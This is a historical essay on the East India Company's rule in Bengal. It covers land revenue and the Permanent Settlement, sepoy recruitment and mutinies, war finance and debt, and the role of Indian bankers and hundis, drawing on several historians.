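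Dutt was hostile to the Company, but Harry Verelst, who governed Bengal from 1767 to 1769, gave much the same account. Verelst told the directors that under the divided authority "the native grew uncertain where his obedience was due". He wrote that the nawab's officials had also escaped close control and behaved even more boldly. In September 1768, after almost nineteen years in Bengal, he warned that the Company could not raise the land tax much further and should have lowered it for a time to encourage cultivation. The directors kept asking for more, and gross collections fell by only about 12 per cent in 1769–70, as famine spread through the province.

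### Exports paid for with taxes

Before the Company had territory, it bought Indian goods mainly with silver, because it could sell few British goods in India. In the 1740s and early 1750s it usually exported between £450,000 and £950,000 of bullion a year. The House of Commons Committee of Secrecy's *Third Report* (1773) lists bullion exports of £795,007 in 1756–57, £54,968 in 1766–67 and none in 1767–68. The Company's sales in London rose from about £2.1 million in 1756–57 to £3.5 million in 1768–69.

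These figures cover all the Company's settlements, and the fall began before the diwani. Bullion exports were already down to £172,604 in 1758–59, when Mir Jafar's payments were reaching Calcutta. They recovered to between about £160,000 and £300,000 a year after 1768. The grant of 1765 therefore gave the Company a regular income with which to continue a change already under way.

From 1766 the Company set aside part of Bengal's revenue for its investment, the goods it bought each year for sale in Europe. It spent about £500,000 a year at first and more than £1 million a year by the late 1770s. Its agents advanced tax money to weavers and other producers, and the Company shipped the finished goods to London and sold them for sterling. It did not send the surplus home as silver because Bengal was already short of coin and silver bought more there than in Europe. The weavers were paid, but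 with money from other people in Bengal, and very little came back from Britain in exchange for the cloth.

Verelst put Bengal's exports for 1766 to 1768 at £6,311,250 and its imports at £624,375. Dutt cited these figures as evidence of an "Economic Drain" from India to Britain, in which he also counted the savings British officials sent home. Verelst was defending his own record and had a reason to stress how much London was taking, so his ten-to-one ratio of exports to imports may be too high. The fall in silver shipments still makes a large imbalance credible. French, Dutch and Danish traders did not make up for that fall, since much of the money they spent in Bengal was lent to them by Company servants for repayment in Europe.

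The Company could now also use the powers of a government on the people who supplied it. In March 1769 the directors told their officials in Calcutta to encourage the production of raw silk and discourage silk weaving, which competed with weaving in Britain. They wanted silk-winders to work only in the Company's factories and suggested "severe penalties" for those who worked at home.

### Hastings takes over

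The directors blamed the Indian deputies for the disappointing revenue, and in August 1771 they ordered their government in Calcutta to "stand forth as Duan". Warren Hastings, the new governor, carried out the order in April 1772. He had the deputies, Reza Khan and Shitab Rai, brought to Calcutta under guard to face corruption charges. The Company later cleared both men. Hastings also moved the central revenue office to Calcutta.

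Travers, in *Empires of Complaints* (2022), draws on a Persian history by a local nobleman, Ghulam Husain Khan, to describe how the news reached Patna. The Company's chief there, George Vansittart, assembled the city's notables in the fort, and his scribe read them the order in Persian. Ghulam Husain asked Vansittart who would hear petitions, since Shitab Rai had given two parts of every day to public business. Vansittart replied that he was not used to sitting in open court but would see petitioners privately. By Ghulam Husain's account, Vansittart kept his word, but he soon left the post, and people found it harder to get a hearing.

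Hastings used the diwani to stretch a diwan's power to judge land and revenue disputes into authority over all civil cases, according to *The Influence of Mughal Law*, Saksena's review of Travers's book. The Company's new judges drew on Mughal deeds, local custom, and Muslim and Hindu law, and the British kept Persian as an official language until the 1830s. Travers argues that these courts helped turn military control into legal authority, because Indians who brought claims there were also accepting the Company's right to decide them.

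### Auctions and the Permanent Settlement

Hastings still did not know how much tax the land could bear. In 1772 he tried to find out by auctioning the right to collect each district's revenue for five years. Indian rulers had long used tax farmers but, according to Dutt, had seldom removed zamindars from estates that were hereditary by custom.

The Company had already tried this on a smaller scale in 1762, when it auctioned three-year leases in Burdwan and Midnapore. Verelst described how existing holders offered more than the land was worth to keep their homes. Men with no money then bid higher still, since they had nothing to lose, and raised their first payment by squeezing the cultivators. A short lease also gave the winner little reason to spend money on the land. Under Hastings the bidders included the banians, Indian commercial agents who often acted for British officials, so an official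 could have a private interest in a lease he was supposed to supervise. Many leaseholders promised more than they could collect, and when these leases ran out in 1777 the Company went back to settling the tax a year at a time.

Philip Francis, Hastings's main opponent on the Calcutta council, argued for the rights of the landholders against this kind of central control. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, took a similar view. In the Permanent Settlement of 1793 he recognised the zamindars as owners of their land and permanently fixed the tax on each estate at about nine-tenths of the rent the Company expected them to collect. The Company could sell a zamindar's estate if he paid late, and many old families lost land this way over the next few years. Cornwallis did not fix the rents that cultivators paid to the zamindars.

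Travers sees 1793 as the end of a process in which the Company had spent decades taking over Mughal taxation and justice and remaking them for its own purposes. Historians have often described it, as Cornwallis did, as the moment when English ideas of property and law replaced Mughal practice. Travers is persuasive about where the institutions came from, but the taxpayer's position had still changed a great deal, and he himself calls the Company's tax demands unprecedented and inflexible. A zamindar who fell behind under the nawabs might be treated harshly but would usually keep his estate, whereas after 1793 he could lose it over a single missed payment.

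The Company gained a more predictable income, which made borrowing easier. It also gave up the right to raise the land tax as Bengal's agriculture recovered and grew, so any large increase in land revenue after 1793 had to come from territory outside the settlement.

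## Why did Indian soldiers fight for the Company?

Most Indian soldiers fought for the Company because it paid them regularly, and because men in India had hired themselves out as soldiers to all kinds of rulers for centuries. In a 2022 post for Cambridge University Press, the historian Christina Welsch discusses Madar Khan, a South Indian Muslim who enlisted as a sepoy, and says she thinks it is anachronistic to judge such men by modern ideas of national or racial identity. Their reasons are hard to recover because, as she explains in *The Company's Sword* (2022), almost nothing that sepoys wrote survives from the Company's time. Historians mostly have to infer those reasons from the terms soldiers accepted and the occasions when they refused to serve.

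### The market for soldiers in north India

*Peasants Fighting for a Living in Early Modern North India* (Kolff 2013) describes Hindustan, the plain between the Punjab and Bengal, as a region where soldiering was part of farming life. The monsoon was unreliable, so families sent sons out to earn cash as protection against a bad harvest. Some men fought in the dry months and came home when the rains began. Others left at about seventeen and served until they were forty. They already knew how to use weapons. Around 1650, ploughmen near Agra worked with muskets slung on their backs. In the 1590s, a census by the emperor Akbar registered some 4 million foot soldiers in the service of landholders, far more than he could employ or disarm.

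A peasant seldom dealt with a ruler directly. He joined a broker, who might be the head of a local clan or, by the eighteenth century, a jamadar, a recruiter who also commanded his men in the field. The broker bargained with rulers over terms and could take his men elsewhere. The soldiers were far more loyal to him than to the state that hired him. In the 1530s, when the Afghan leader Sher Shah was fighting the Mughal emperor Humayun, the leading clan of brokers, the Ujjainiyas, split into factions so that their men could find work on either side.

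This kind of service, called naukari, was honourable. Recruits of any caste bathed in a sacred tank at Buxar to become "tigers", and after long service another ritual freed them to return to farming. Soldiers from the area became known as Baksariyas, after the town. The Company was paying some of them by the 1710s, and others fought under Clive in 1757. The Company was one more foreign employer in this market, after the Afghans and the Mughals. Kolff, who first set out this history in *Naukar, Rajput, and Sepoy* (1990), doubts that the word "mercenary" means much before the age of nationalism.

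The Company raised its first sepoys in the south, outside the region Kolff studied, but soldiers there changed employers easily too. Robert Johnson (2013), in *True to Their Salt*, notes that only about 120 of Clive's sepoys came through the siege of Arcot in 1751, yet a later force of 600 called itself the "veterans of Arcot". He thinks some of the extra men may have come over from the French.

### Pay, pensions and land

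A Company sepoy in the 1750s earned 6 rupees a month, or about £9 a year. Johnson reports that many Indian rulers rarely paid their men for more than eight months of the year. At the same monthly rate, their soldiers would rarely have received more than 48 rupees a year, compared with a sepoy's 72. These rulers also often paid late, and commanders pocketed wages for soldiers who did not exist. The Company gave advances, and from 1762 it let sepoys overseas send part of their wages to their families. Under rules of 1790, a Bengal sepoy could send his family a ticket to exchange for cash at the district treasury.

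Soldiers also received batta, extra pay for campaigning or serving away from their home station. They could lose it when the Company annexed a province, because service there no longer counted as foreign. In 1844 the 34th Bengal Native Infantry refused to march to newly annexed Sind without the extra money, and the Company disbanded the regiment.

From the 1780s the Company gave land to many "invalids", soldiers its surgeons had declared unfit. Alavi (1993), in *The Company Army and Rural Society*, shows that the Company often chose waste or forest land and put several of the invalids' colonies close to powerful landholders, where loyal veterans could be useful. Some of the land was very poor. At Burrye, beside the Ganges, much of the grant could not be cultivated until the river changed course in the 1790s, and then the neighbouring zamindars tried to take it. By 1810 some invalids were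 asking to exchange their land for cash.

The Company stopped making new grants in Bihar and Benares in 1811 and relied more on pensions. A retired sepoy generally received 4 rupees a month, a sergeant 7 and a subadar, the senior Indian officer of a company, 25. A sepoy who had lost a limb or his sight received 3 more. Veterans in Awadh could also take village disputes to its ruler through British officers. Alavi found that local officials often decided these cases wrongly in the veteran's favour to please the ruler's agent. For a family with land to defend, that influence may have been worth as much as the pension.

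### Caste in the Bengal army

The Bengal army took particular care over caste. In 1779 Hastings sent reinforcements to Bombay overland because he believed a sea voyage would offend the sepoys' religion. Ten years later, sepoys who volunteered for an expedition to Sumatra supervised the filling of their own water casks and chose their food. Bengal sepoys also lived in huts instead of barracks, so they could more easily keep their own rules about cooking and eating.

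High-caste men came to dominate the Bengal infantry. According to figures in Peers's *Between Mars and Mammon* (1995), Brahmins and Rajputs, the priestly and warrior castes, made up about two-thirds of the recruits in each of two Bengal regiments in the 1820s. In one regiment, 60 per cent of the recruits came from Awadh, which still had its own ruler, so most of its recruits were not the Company's subjects.

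Johnson attributes the pattern partly to British preferences. Officers wanted tall men from wheat-growing districts, and thought Brahmins could persuade other sturdy peasants to enlist. Kolff attributes it mostly to the soldiers themselves. Regiments filled vacancies with the relatives and neighbours of men already serving, so when jobs became scarce, the landholding castes kept them for their own people and shut out groups such as the Pasis, a low caste who had fought for Clive. Kolff is probably right, because the same thing had already begun in the Raja of Benares's army, where British officers were not choosing the recruits. But the Company's officers clearly welcomed the result.

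### Who commanded a battalion?

The Company's first Indian officers were contractors who supplied their own men. In the 1750s new contracts made it clear to each soldier that he served the Company and drew his pay from it. This weakened the contractors, who might otherwise have taken all their men to another employer.

In 1759 Madras began to form its sepoys into larger battalions, and by 1763 it had ten. Each battalion had nine companies of 120 men. A subadar led each company, with jamadars (now a junior officer's rank) below him, then havildars and naiks, equivalent to sergeants and corporals. Two British officers commanded the battalion, and three European sergeant-majors each supervised three companies. Each battalion also had an Indian commandant, who in Johnson's view probably advised the British on custom and kept up the link with the recruiting villages. After reforms that began in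 1796, a battalion had up to 22 British officers, and the Indian officers lost much of their importance.

An Indian officer remained subordinate to the most junior British officer, however long he served. The historian Channa Wickremesekera, whose work Johnson discusses, argues that Europeans thought Indians incapable of leadership or initiative. The Company also had reason to fear an Indian commander with his own following. Yusuf Khan, who rose to lead its sepoys in the south, tried to make himself ruler of Madurai in the 1760s. The Company and the Nawab of Arcot besieged him there, and the nawab hanged him in 1764. Welsch adds that self-interest played a part, since British officers strengthened their position in the Company by claiming that only they could control the sepoys.

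In practice, Indian officers often did British officers' work. Many British officers preferred better-paid administrative posts, and Peers calculates that only 35 per cent of the Bengal army's officers were with their regiments in 1820. In 1823, one regiment was so short of British officers that Indians commanded six of its ten companies.

### The size of the army

The Company's forces grew more than eightfold between 1763 and 1805, though the early totals are approximate. Welsch writes that by 1805 they outnumbered the British Army, and that European officers made up only 1 or 2 per cent of them.

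| Date | Force | Total | Indian and European soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1763 | The Company's three armies | about 18,000 | mostly Indian |
| 1766 | Bengal army only | about 17,500 | 14,000–15,000 Indian, 3,000 European |
| 1782 | The Company's three armies | about 115,000 | about nine-tenths Indian |
| 1805 | The Company's three armies | about 155,000 | overwhelmingly Indian |
| 1844 | The Company's three armies | 250,030 | 235,446 Indian, 14,584 European |
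| 1857 | Company and Crown troops in India | about 280,000 | about 235,000 Indian, 45,000 European |

The Company could not have built an army of this size from Europeans. In 1761–62 its recruiters in Britain found only 197 men. Europeans also fell ill more often. In Clive's troop return of April 1757, 14 per cent of the European rank and file were sick, compared with 3 per cent of the sepoys. The historian Gerald Bryant argues that the Company preferred Indians for garrison work because they coped better with the climate.

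### Did drill and weapons decide the wars?

European methods gave the Company an advantage in the 1740s and 1750s, but the gap in small arms was narrow. According to Johnson, the Indian matchlock fired faster and slightly further than the European flintlock, although well-trained men with flintlocks could match its speed. Within a few years, every army in India was using flintlocks. Light field guns made a bigger difference. At Trichinopoly in May 1754, three British six-pounders devastated French infantry at close range.

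Johnson gives most weight to discipline, which let infantry take losses and keep firing. At Volconda in 1752, a Company force made up almost entirely of Indians charged a French battery with bayonets and killed or captured the defenders. Wickremesekera argues that the sepoys played a smaller part, mostly guarding baggage and supply lines while European troops led the main assaults. Volconda shows that sepoys could also carry out an assault when the Company let them.

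By the later eighteenth century, several Indian rulers had foundries for cast-iron guns and battalions drilled by European officers. Mysore and the Marathas could both fight the Company on roughly equal terms. At Assaye in 1803, Maratha guns and infantry killed or wounded about 1,600 of Arthur Wellesley's men before he won. Peers concludes that the British had no decisive technological advantage until the mid-nineteenth century, after they had made most of their conquests.

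A chapter in *Transnational Soldiers* contrasts two recent approaches to the Company's later victories. Kaushik Roy describes how Indian armies combined Western and customary practices at different speeds. Randolf Cooper argues that the Company won in the early nineteenth century because it had come to dominate the market for soldiers.

Cooper's argument explains the wars after 1800 better than differences in weapons do. A ruler could buy muskets and hire a drill instructor, but he lost the benefit if he failed to pay the trained men and they left. In 1803 the Company offered to pay British officers serving the Maratha commander Sindhia if they left him, and many accepted. Each state the Company defeated also left soldiers with one fewer possible employer. Alavi describes Rohilla, Afghan and Mewati horsemen who lost their work when north Indian states collapsed in the 1780s, and whose prospects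 worsened after the Company broke Sindhia's power. Some of Sindhia's cavalry went straight into the Company's service under James Skinner, one of Sindhia's former officers. But the Company could outbid its rivals only while it had enough taxes and loans. The discipline that Johnson describes also still mattered once the fighting began.

### Mutinies before 1857

The Company's growing control of this market weakened the sepoys' position. Kolff argues that once a soldier had no other state to go to, he could no longer bargain over his terms, and the Company treated aggressive bargaining as mutiny. But it was already punishing sepoys severely in the 1760s, when they still had other possible employers.

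Early in 1764, European soldiers in Bengal mutinied over a gratuity that Mir Jafar had promised the army. The sepoys were offered a much smaller share, protested, and won an increase. That September, a sepoy battalion seized its British officers and refused to go on serving. Major Hector Munro surrounded the men, had a court martial condemn the ringleaders, and executed more than twenty by tying them to the mouths of cannon and firing. Four grenadiers are said to have asked to die first, because they always had the place of honour in battle. A month later Munro won the Battle of Buxar with an army of mainly sepoys.

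British officers refused to serve in 1766, also over money. Mir Jafar had doubled their allowance, called batta, while he was paying it, and the directors ordered Clive to cut it. About 200 officers agreed to resign together, each promising to forfeit £500 if he returned to service before the Company restored the allowance. Civilians in Calcutta collected 140,000 rupees to support them. At the fort of Monghyr, 42 officers handed in their commissions, and the European soldiers there took up arms and seemed ready to join them. Two battalions of sepoys forced the soldiers back to their barracks. Clive rewarded the sepoys with double pay for two months. He dismissed a small minority of the officers, including the brigade commander, Sir Robert Fletcher, and took most of the others back.

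Sepoys had died for refusing to serve in 1764, while most of the officers who resigned kept their careers. The officers, however, had not seized anyone. The Company depended on them to command the sepoys, and in 1766 it also needed the sepoys to control the Europeans.

At Vellore, in the Madras Presidency, the main grievance was religious. New dress rules in 1805–06 required sepoys to trim their beards, remove caste marks and earrings on parade, and wear a turban that looked to them like a European hat. On 10 July 1806 the garrison's roughly 1,500 sepoys rose at night and killed about 130 British soldiers and officers. British and Indian cavalry from Arcot retook the fort that morning and killed at least 350 sepoys, many after the fighting had ended. Courts martial later condemned others to death. The Company withdrew the dress rules and recalled the governor, Lord William Bentinck, and the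 commander-in-chief.

Dress was not the only cause, since the mutineers had also appealed to the sons of Mysore's late ruler, Tipu Sultan, who were held by the Company in the fort. Welsch links the revolt to the sepoys' loss of choice as the Company took over south India. British officers blamed civilian interference in the army, which suited their argument that only they could manage sepoys. In 1809 more than 90 per cent of the Madras army's European officers themselves mutinied, and some fought a battle against royal cavalry. The governor, George Barlow, appealed directly to the sepoys for support. London later recalled him, and the officers gained influence in the Madras government.

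In 1824, during the war with Burma, the 47th Bengal Native Infantry at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, refused to march. The men had to arrange transport for their own baggage and could not find bullocks to carry it. They also wanted more batta, the allowance for field service, and many feared that the Company would send them by sea. On 2 November General Sir Edward Paget surrounded them with European troops and artillery. When they would not lay down their arms, his troops opened fire. Estimates of the dead run as high as 180. The army hanged about a dozen men, sentenced others to hard labour in chains, and struck the regiment off its list.

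Officials tended to explain such refusals as superstition about crossing the "black water", but Welsch points out that sepoys also had professional expectations of their employer. The complaints about bullocks and batta at Barrackpore support Welsch's reading. Many other soldiers objected by leaving. According to Alavi's figures, desertions from the Bengal native infantry rose from 687 in 1822 to 5,593 in 1824 and 8,322 in 1825.

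## How did the Company pay for its wars?

The Company paid for its wars with Indian taxes, and when the taxes fell short it borrowed, mostly in India. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) estimates that the Company raised 90 per cent of its war finance in India, even though loans there cost about twice as much as loans in England. An army also needed coin before the taxes came in, and often needed it hundreds of miles from the treasury. Indian bankers helped the Company with both problems.

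### Taxes, sepoys and territory

The Company's revenue and its army supported each other. Land tax from Bengal paid for sepoys, who kept rivals out of the province and backed the tax collectors. Sepoys also won new territory, which brought in more tax, or guarded the lands of allied rulers who paid for the service. Lenders advanced more because the Company had a larger income from which to repay them, so it could put its next army in the field before it had collected the money to pay for it.

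In 1765 Clive forecast a yearly surplus of 122 lakh rupees (12.2 million). At a sepoy's basic pay of 72 rupees a year, that would have covered very roughly 169,000 extra men, more than the Company had in the whole of India in 1805.

But basic pay was a small part of what an army cost. In 1766–67 the Company spent £1,274,093 on civil and military expenses in Bengal, where it had about 17,500 soldiers. That is £73 per soldier, about eight times a sepoy's pay. The £73 covers British officers, field allowances, muskets, cannon, bullocks and forts, but also civil salaries and 3,000 expensive European troops, so it overstates the cost of adding one more sepoy. At £73 a man, Clive's surplus would have paid for about 23,000 extra soldiers, enough to more than double the Bengal army. The true number was somewhere between 23,000 and 169,000.

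Even in its best year, the actual surplus would have paid for only about 17,000 more men at the same rate, or about 10,000 once the Company bought its goods for London. By 1769–70 the surplus was less than the cost of those goods, so the Company would have to borrow for any new war. The Dutch traveller Stavorinus, whom Roy quotes, thought that if the English ever lost their power in Bengal, the cost of their army would probably be the reason.

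### Revenue compared with rival states

The Company still had more money than any Indian state it fought in the late eighteenth century. By Roy's estimates, its revenue in India rose from £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £13 million in 1818. All the Indian states together collected between £14 million and £21 million in 1800, but that money was divided among many governments. Roy's figures for individual territories are below. Those for Indian rulers are rough because few of their accounts survive in usable form.

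| Territory | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per square mile (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1795 | 5.80 | 52.0 |
| The Peshwa's territory, 1800 | 4.00 | 33.0 |
| Awadh, 1801 | 0.79 | 26.5 |
| Mysore, 1799, after losing land to the victors | 0.41 | 14.2 |
| Land taken from the Peshwa, 1818 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Land taken from the Maratha rulers Bhonsle and Sindhia, 1818 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

Indian rulers were as willing as the Company to spend on war. Military costs took about 81 per cent of the Company's revenue in 1796–97 and about 80 per cent of the Peshwa's around 1780. But the Company's revenue grew as it fought, while most of its rivals' revenue shrank. The Peshwa's revenue fell from about £4 million in 1765 to £1.6 million shortly before the British took over.

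Roy attributes this partly to land. The plains and delta of the Ganges may have produced up to four times as much per acre as the dry interior, and a compact, rich territory was cheaper to govern and police. But the nawabs of Bengal and Awadh had ruled the same kind of land without becoming the strongest powers in India, so Roy also points to how each state treated the intermediaries between it and its taxpayers.

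The Marathas gave land in their home territory to commanders, who used the income to keep troops. Commanders further away paid for themselves and sent tribute to the centre. This saved the Peshwa money while the Marathas were expanding, but after their defeat by an Afghan-led army at Panipat in 1761 there were fewer new places to take tribute from, and the commanders at home kept their land. By the time the Peshwa became a British ally, the landholders on his southern frontier paid him almost nothing. In Mysore, Haidar Ali gave his cavalry fixed wages but cut the number of days he paid for, and expected the men to make up the rest by plunder.

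The Company put its money into a regular army under central command. It also made zamindars pay by threatening to sell their estates. According to Roy, Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million under the last nawabs to over £5 million some 25 years after the takeover, entirely because the Company took more from the landlords. The threat of sale explains the later growth better than the early growth. By the parliamentary figures Dutt compiled, gross collections had already reached £3.8 million in 1766–67, long before the Company regularly sold estates. The early increase probably owed more to the Company's troops and its constant pressure on the Indian deputies.

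### Wellesley's wars and the debt

In 1793 Parliament expected the Company to pay off most of its Indian debt. According to Hansard's report of 11 March 1806, Lord Ossulston reminded the Commons that the plan was to reduce about £7 million of interest-bearing debt to £2 million. Creditors in India could exchange their claims for bills on the directors in London, up to £500,000 a year. After becoming governor-general in 1798, Richard Wellesley conquered Mysore, sent troops to Egypt to fight the French, and went to war with the Marathas in 1803.

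The Company's debt in India grew from £8.1 million in 1793 to £22.5 million in April 1804, according to a speech by Lord Castlereagh, who had just left office as the minister responsible for India (Hansard, *Commons Sitting of 18 July 1806*). He expected the figure for April 1806 to be about £6 million higher. IANS's *First principle of British foreign policy*, a news agency feature, reports that the debt rose from roughly £11 million to over £31 million under Wellesley.

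By Castlereagh's figures, the Company owed about twice its annual revenue in 1806. Roy writes that the debt rose from 1.2 times revenue in 1793 to more than three times in 1809. At the revenue Castlereagh expected, the 1809 ratio would mean a debt of over £42 million, which seems too high compared with the other figures.

Castlereagh argued that the wars had used up very little of the borrowed money. He set thirteen years of revenue against thirteen years of charges in India, including interest, and found a shortfall of only £1.2 million. The timing of the shortfall makes his argument look weaker:

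| Year ending April | Revenue (£ million) | Charges (£ million) | Balance (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1794–1803 (ten years) | 94.8 | 91.4 | +3.3 |
| 1804 | 13.3 | 14.7 | −1.5 |
| 1805 (estimate) | 13.6 | 15.0 | −1.4 |
| 1806 (estimate) | 14.3 | 16.7 | −2.4 |

The balances add up to a deficit of about £2 million, which Castlereagh reduced by excluding £730,000 of interest paid to a fund for repaying the debt. The Company had a surplus over the first ten years and lost £5.3 million in the next three, during and just after the war with the Marathas.

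That still leaves most of the new debt unexplained. Castlereagh thought that a good part of it had gone into the Company's trade, which needed more capital than its shareholders had provided, and he admitted that only extreme necessity could justify borrowing for trade at Indian rates of interest. He may have been right about where the money went, but borrowing for trade is hard to separate from borrowing for war. Tax revenue spent on a campaign could not buy goods for London, so the Company had to borrow if it wanted both. Wellesley knew that Indian credit was expensive. *Trade and Finance in the Bengal Presidency 1793-1833* describes how he let private merchants use Indian ships, partly to attract cheaper capital from England.

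### Poor conquests and Bengal's subsidy

Some of the territory the Company won brought in very little revenue. In 1818 it took about 120,000 square miles from the Peshwa, Bhonsle and Sindhia. This area was larger than Bengal, but by the figures Roy uses it yielded only about £750,000 a year, an eighth of Bengal's revenue in 1795. Roy thinks the figures for Bhonsle and Sindhia are too low, but even if the land taken from them had yielded three times as much, the total would have been less than a quarter of Bengal's. The Punjab, which the Company annexed in 1849, yielded about £12 per square mile in 1853, compared with £72 in the Bengal Presidency.

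These conquests also made the Company more secure, since a defeated ruler could no longer raid its richer provinces or hire soldiers to fight it. But the Company had to keep troops in the new territory, and local taxes often did not cover their cost.

Madras and Bombay repeatedly spent more than they collected, especially in wartime, and Bengal made up much of the difference. Around 1800 Bengal produced roughly 70 per cent of the Company's Indian revenue. Its government in Calcutta sent the other two coin and supplies or let them draw bills on its treasury. Bombay had very little territory until the nineteenth century and could not have fought the Marathas on its own income. Bengal's taxpayers were therefore paying for wars on the other side of India, and the transfers helped to drain the province of silver.

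Bérubé (2020), in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788*, argues that the grant of Bengal's taxes also gave the Company the military burdens of a territorial empire. The accounts support this argument, as the government of India ran a deficit in 33 of the years between 1814 and 1859. Conquest never brought the steady surplus that Clive had promised, but revenue grew fast enough that lenders kept lending. Interest payments fell from nearly 20 per cent of revenue to 12 per cent in the decade of the last Maratha war, and by 1833 the debt had fallen to about twice the Company's annual revenue.

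### How a hundi worked

A hundi was a banker's written order to an agent in another town to pay a certain sum, either on sight or after a fixed number of days. Suppose the Company had tax money in Calcutta and an army near Surat, on the west coast. It could pay the money to a banker in Calcutta, who took a fee and wrote a hundi addressed to his partner in Surat. A runner carried the hundi across India, and the army's paymaster exchanged it for coin. The partner had the coin because merchants in Surat who owed money in Bengal had bought hundis going the other way. The bankers only had to move enough silver to cover the difference between the payments in each direction.

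The alternative was to send the coin by road. At about 11.5 grams a rupee, a month's basic pay for 10,000 sepoys came to nearly 700 kilograms of silver, which needed pack animals and an armed guard. Different rupees circulated in different regions, so an army could also lose part of its pay if it arrived with coins the local market did not want. Leonard (1981), in *Indigenous Banking Firms in Mughal India*, points out that moneychangers under the Mughals accepted older coins only at a discount that they set themselves.

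Bills could also provide credit. If Bombay was short of cash, it could sell a banker a bill that Calcutta would pay some weeks later. The banker handed over rupees at once, so Bombay could borrow against Bengal's revenue before any of it had crossed India.

Credit also helped feed the Company's army. In 1803 Parsi merchants in Bombay took contracts to supply its troops and brought in rice from Bengal by sea. The Marathas relied on the Banjaras, carriers who moved grain overland on trains of bullocks. These trains were slow and enemies could cut them off, and Roy notes that Maratha troops were starving at the start of several battles.

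### Why bankers lent to the Company

Lending to a ruler could be dangerous. *Bankrolling Empire* (Sheth 2023) follows four generations of the Jhaveris, a family of jewellers and bankers in Ahmedabad. In October 1726 the Mughal governor of Gujarat, Sarbuland Khan, needed money to fight his rivals. He had already borrowed several hundred thousand rupees from Khushalchand Jhaveri and showed no sign of repaying him. When Khushalchand hesitated to lend more, the governor whipped him in front of the city's leading men and sent officials to dig up his house for hidden valuables. Three days later the governor whipped him again and took another 200,000 rupees.

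The Company was usually a safer borrower. It had a regular revenue, and because it needed to borrow again, it had good reason to pay its interest on time. Its fortified ports protected merchants' property from raids. It also created business for bankers, because landholders needed advances to pay their taxes on the due date. Open's review of a later book by Roy describes a "flight of capital" to Calcutta, Bombay and Madras as merchants escaped the wars between Indian states. British people lent as well, and many of the Company's servants put their savings into its bonds.

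Roy describes "elemental distrust" between the bankers and the Company, and he doubts that bankers decided which states succeeded. He thinks states mostly attracted lenders by succeeding, since a state with a secure revenue could always find them. Lakshmi Subramanian, a historian of western India, gives the bankers a much larger part in the Company's victory. The histories of the Jagat Seths and the bankers of Surat and Benares help in judging between the two views, because these bankers dealt with the Company at different stages of its rise.

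The Jagat Seths, who dominated the supply of silver to Bengal's mint, joined the plot of 1757 before the Company had much revenue. They expected the new nawab to keep needing a banker. But in 1763 Mir Qasim, who suspected them of favouring the British, had the two heads of the family killed. Once the Company collected the taxes itself, it had less and less reason to pay their heirs to handle the money. Roy's argument does not work well for 1757, when the bankers backed a trading company with a small army, but it fits the later period, because the family's bank declined when it lost control of the revenue.

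Surat was the main Mughal port on the west coast, and several officials competed to tax its merchants. In 1759 the Company seized the castle with the support of many of the merchants. The emperor then confirmed it as commander of the castle and of the Mughal fleet there. Subramanian (1996), in *Indigenous capital and imperial expansion*, calls the arrangement that followed an "Anglo-Bania order". The Banias, who were Hindu and Jain merchants and bankers, supplied Bombay with credit in return for the Company's protection. In 1795 Muslim crowds in Surat attacked the Banias, and Subramanian treats the riot as a challenge to this order. Another historian disputed her explanation of the riot and her picture of the Banias.

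According to the publisher's summary of *Indigenous capital and imperial expansion*, the bankers' help and the hundi transfers they arranged across India were essential to the Company's defeat of the Marathas. Revenue still mattered, as Roy argues, because it gave the bankers more reason to trust the Company. The Company had little land near Surat in 1759, but after 1765 the bankers there could buy Bombay's bills knowing that Bengal's taxes backed them. Their purchases let Bombay use Bengal's revenue much sooner than it otherwise could have.

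Benares, a pilgrimage city on the Ganges, lay between Bengal's treasury and the armies facing the Marathas. It passed from Awadh to the Company in the 1770s. Its larger banking houses, such as Gopal Das's, had agents in distant cities and could take money in Bengal and pay out coin further west. According to Open, Roy writes that the city's bankers feared the collapse of government more than they feared British rule, and that they often declared their full support for the Company. These declarations are weak evidence of support because the bankers were addressing the government that ruled them, but their willingness to handle its money is better evidence.

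Other bankers were lending to the Marathas, who by one estimate borrowed 10 million rupees in the 1760s. About a third of the Peshwa's net income then went toward his debts. A lender comparing the two sides around 1800 could see that the British were more likely to repay him, whether or not he liked them.

### Did bankers bring down the Mughals?

Karen Leonard, a historian of India, proposed in 1979 that bankers had played a similar part in the fall of the Mughal empire. In her "great firm" theory, the state could not work without the leading banking houses. Between about 1650 and 1750 these houses moved their credit and trade to regional rulers and the European companies, which contributed to the empire's collapse.

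John F. Richards, a historian of the Mughals, accepted her account of what bankers did in the eighteenth century but not of what they did earlier. He argued that the empire had financed itself through land tax, plunder and tribute, and had built up large reserves of treasure. Its officials employed private bankers but did not depend on big long-term loans from them. Most official money travelled with messengers and armed escorts rather than by hundi. If he was right, the bankers could not have ruined the emperors by leaving.

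Leonard replied in 1981 that she had been writing about working capital, the short-term credit that kept armies and officials going until revenue arrived, and had never claimed that the empire depended on long-term loans. She cited Irfan Habib, an authority on the Mughal economy, who believed that the government and its officials sent about as much money by hundi as merchants did, if not more. She also argued that a wealthy, self-sufficient state was hard to reconcile with the empire's weakness after 1700.

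Leonard and Richards could draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Richards had found that the army of the Mughal general Jai Singh once waited five months for money from the treasury, and that the official letters mentioned neither serious distress nor private bankers. Leonard inferred that local merchants or bankers must have given Jai Singh credit, because "an army runs on its stomach, not its manuals". Her guess is reasonable, but it rests on what the sources leave out and cannot show how often armies depended on bankers.

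Sheth argues from the history of the Jhaveri family that Richards was right about the seventeenth century and Leonard was right about the states that came afterwards. The Mughals took money from the Jhaveris in emergencies, such as the war between Shah Jahan's sons in 1658, but they did not need it to run the state, and the family could not dictate terms to them. The later states depended heavily on private finance. In Sheth's account, the empire's long war in the Deccan emptied the treasury, and governors then borrowed from bankers and finally robbed them. Bankers looked for new rulers to support because the old ones were already failing.

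Sheth's order of events seems more likely than Leonard's, though evidence from one family in one province cannot settle the question for the whole empire. It also fits Khushalchand's experience in 1726, when the governor beat a banker who had already lent to him. The dispute matters less for the Company's conquest than it might seem, since Leonard and Richards agreed that by the eighteenth century bankers were financing the regional powers and the European companies.

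### What became of the bankers

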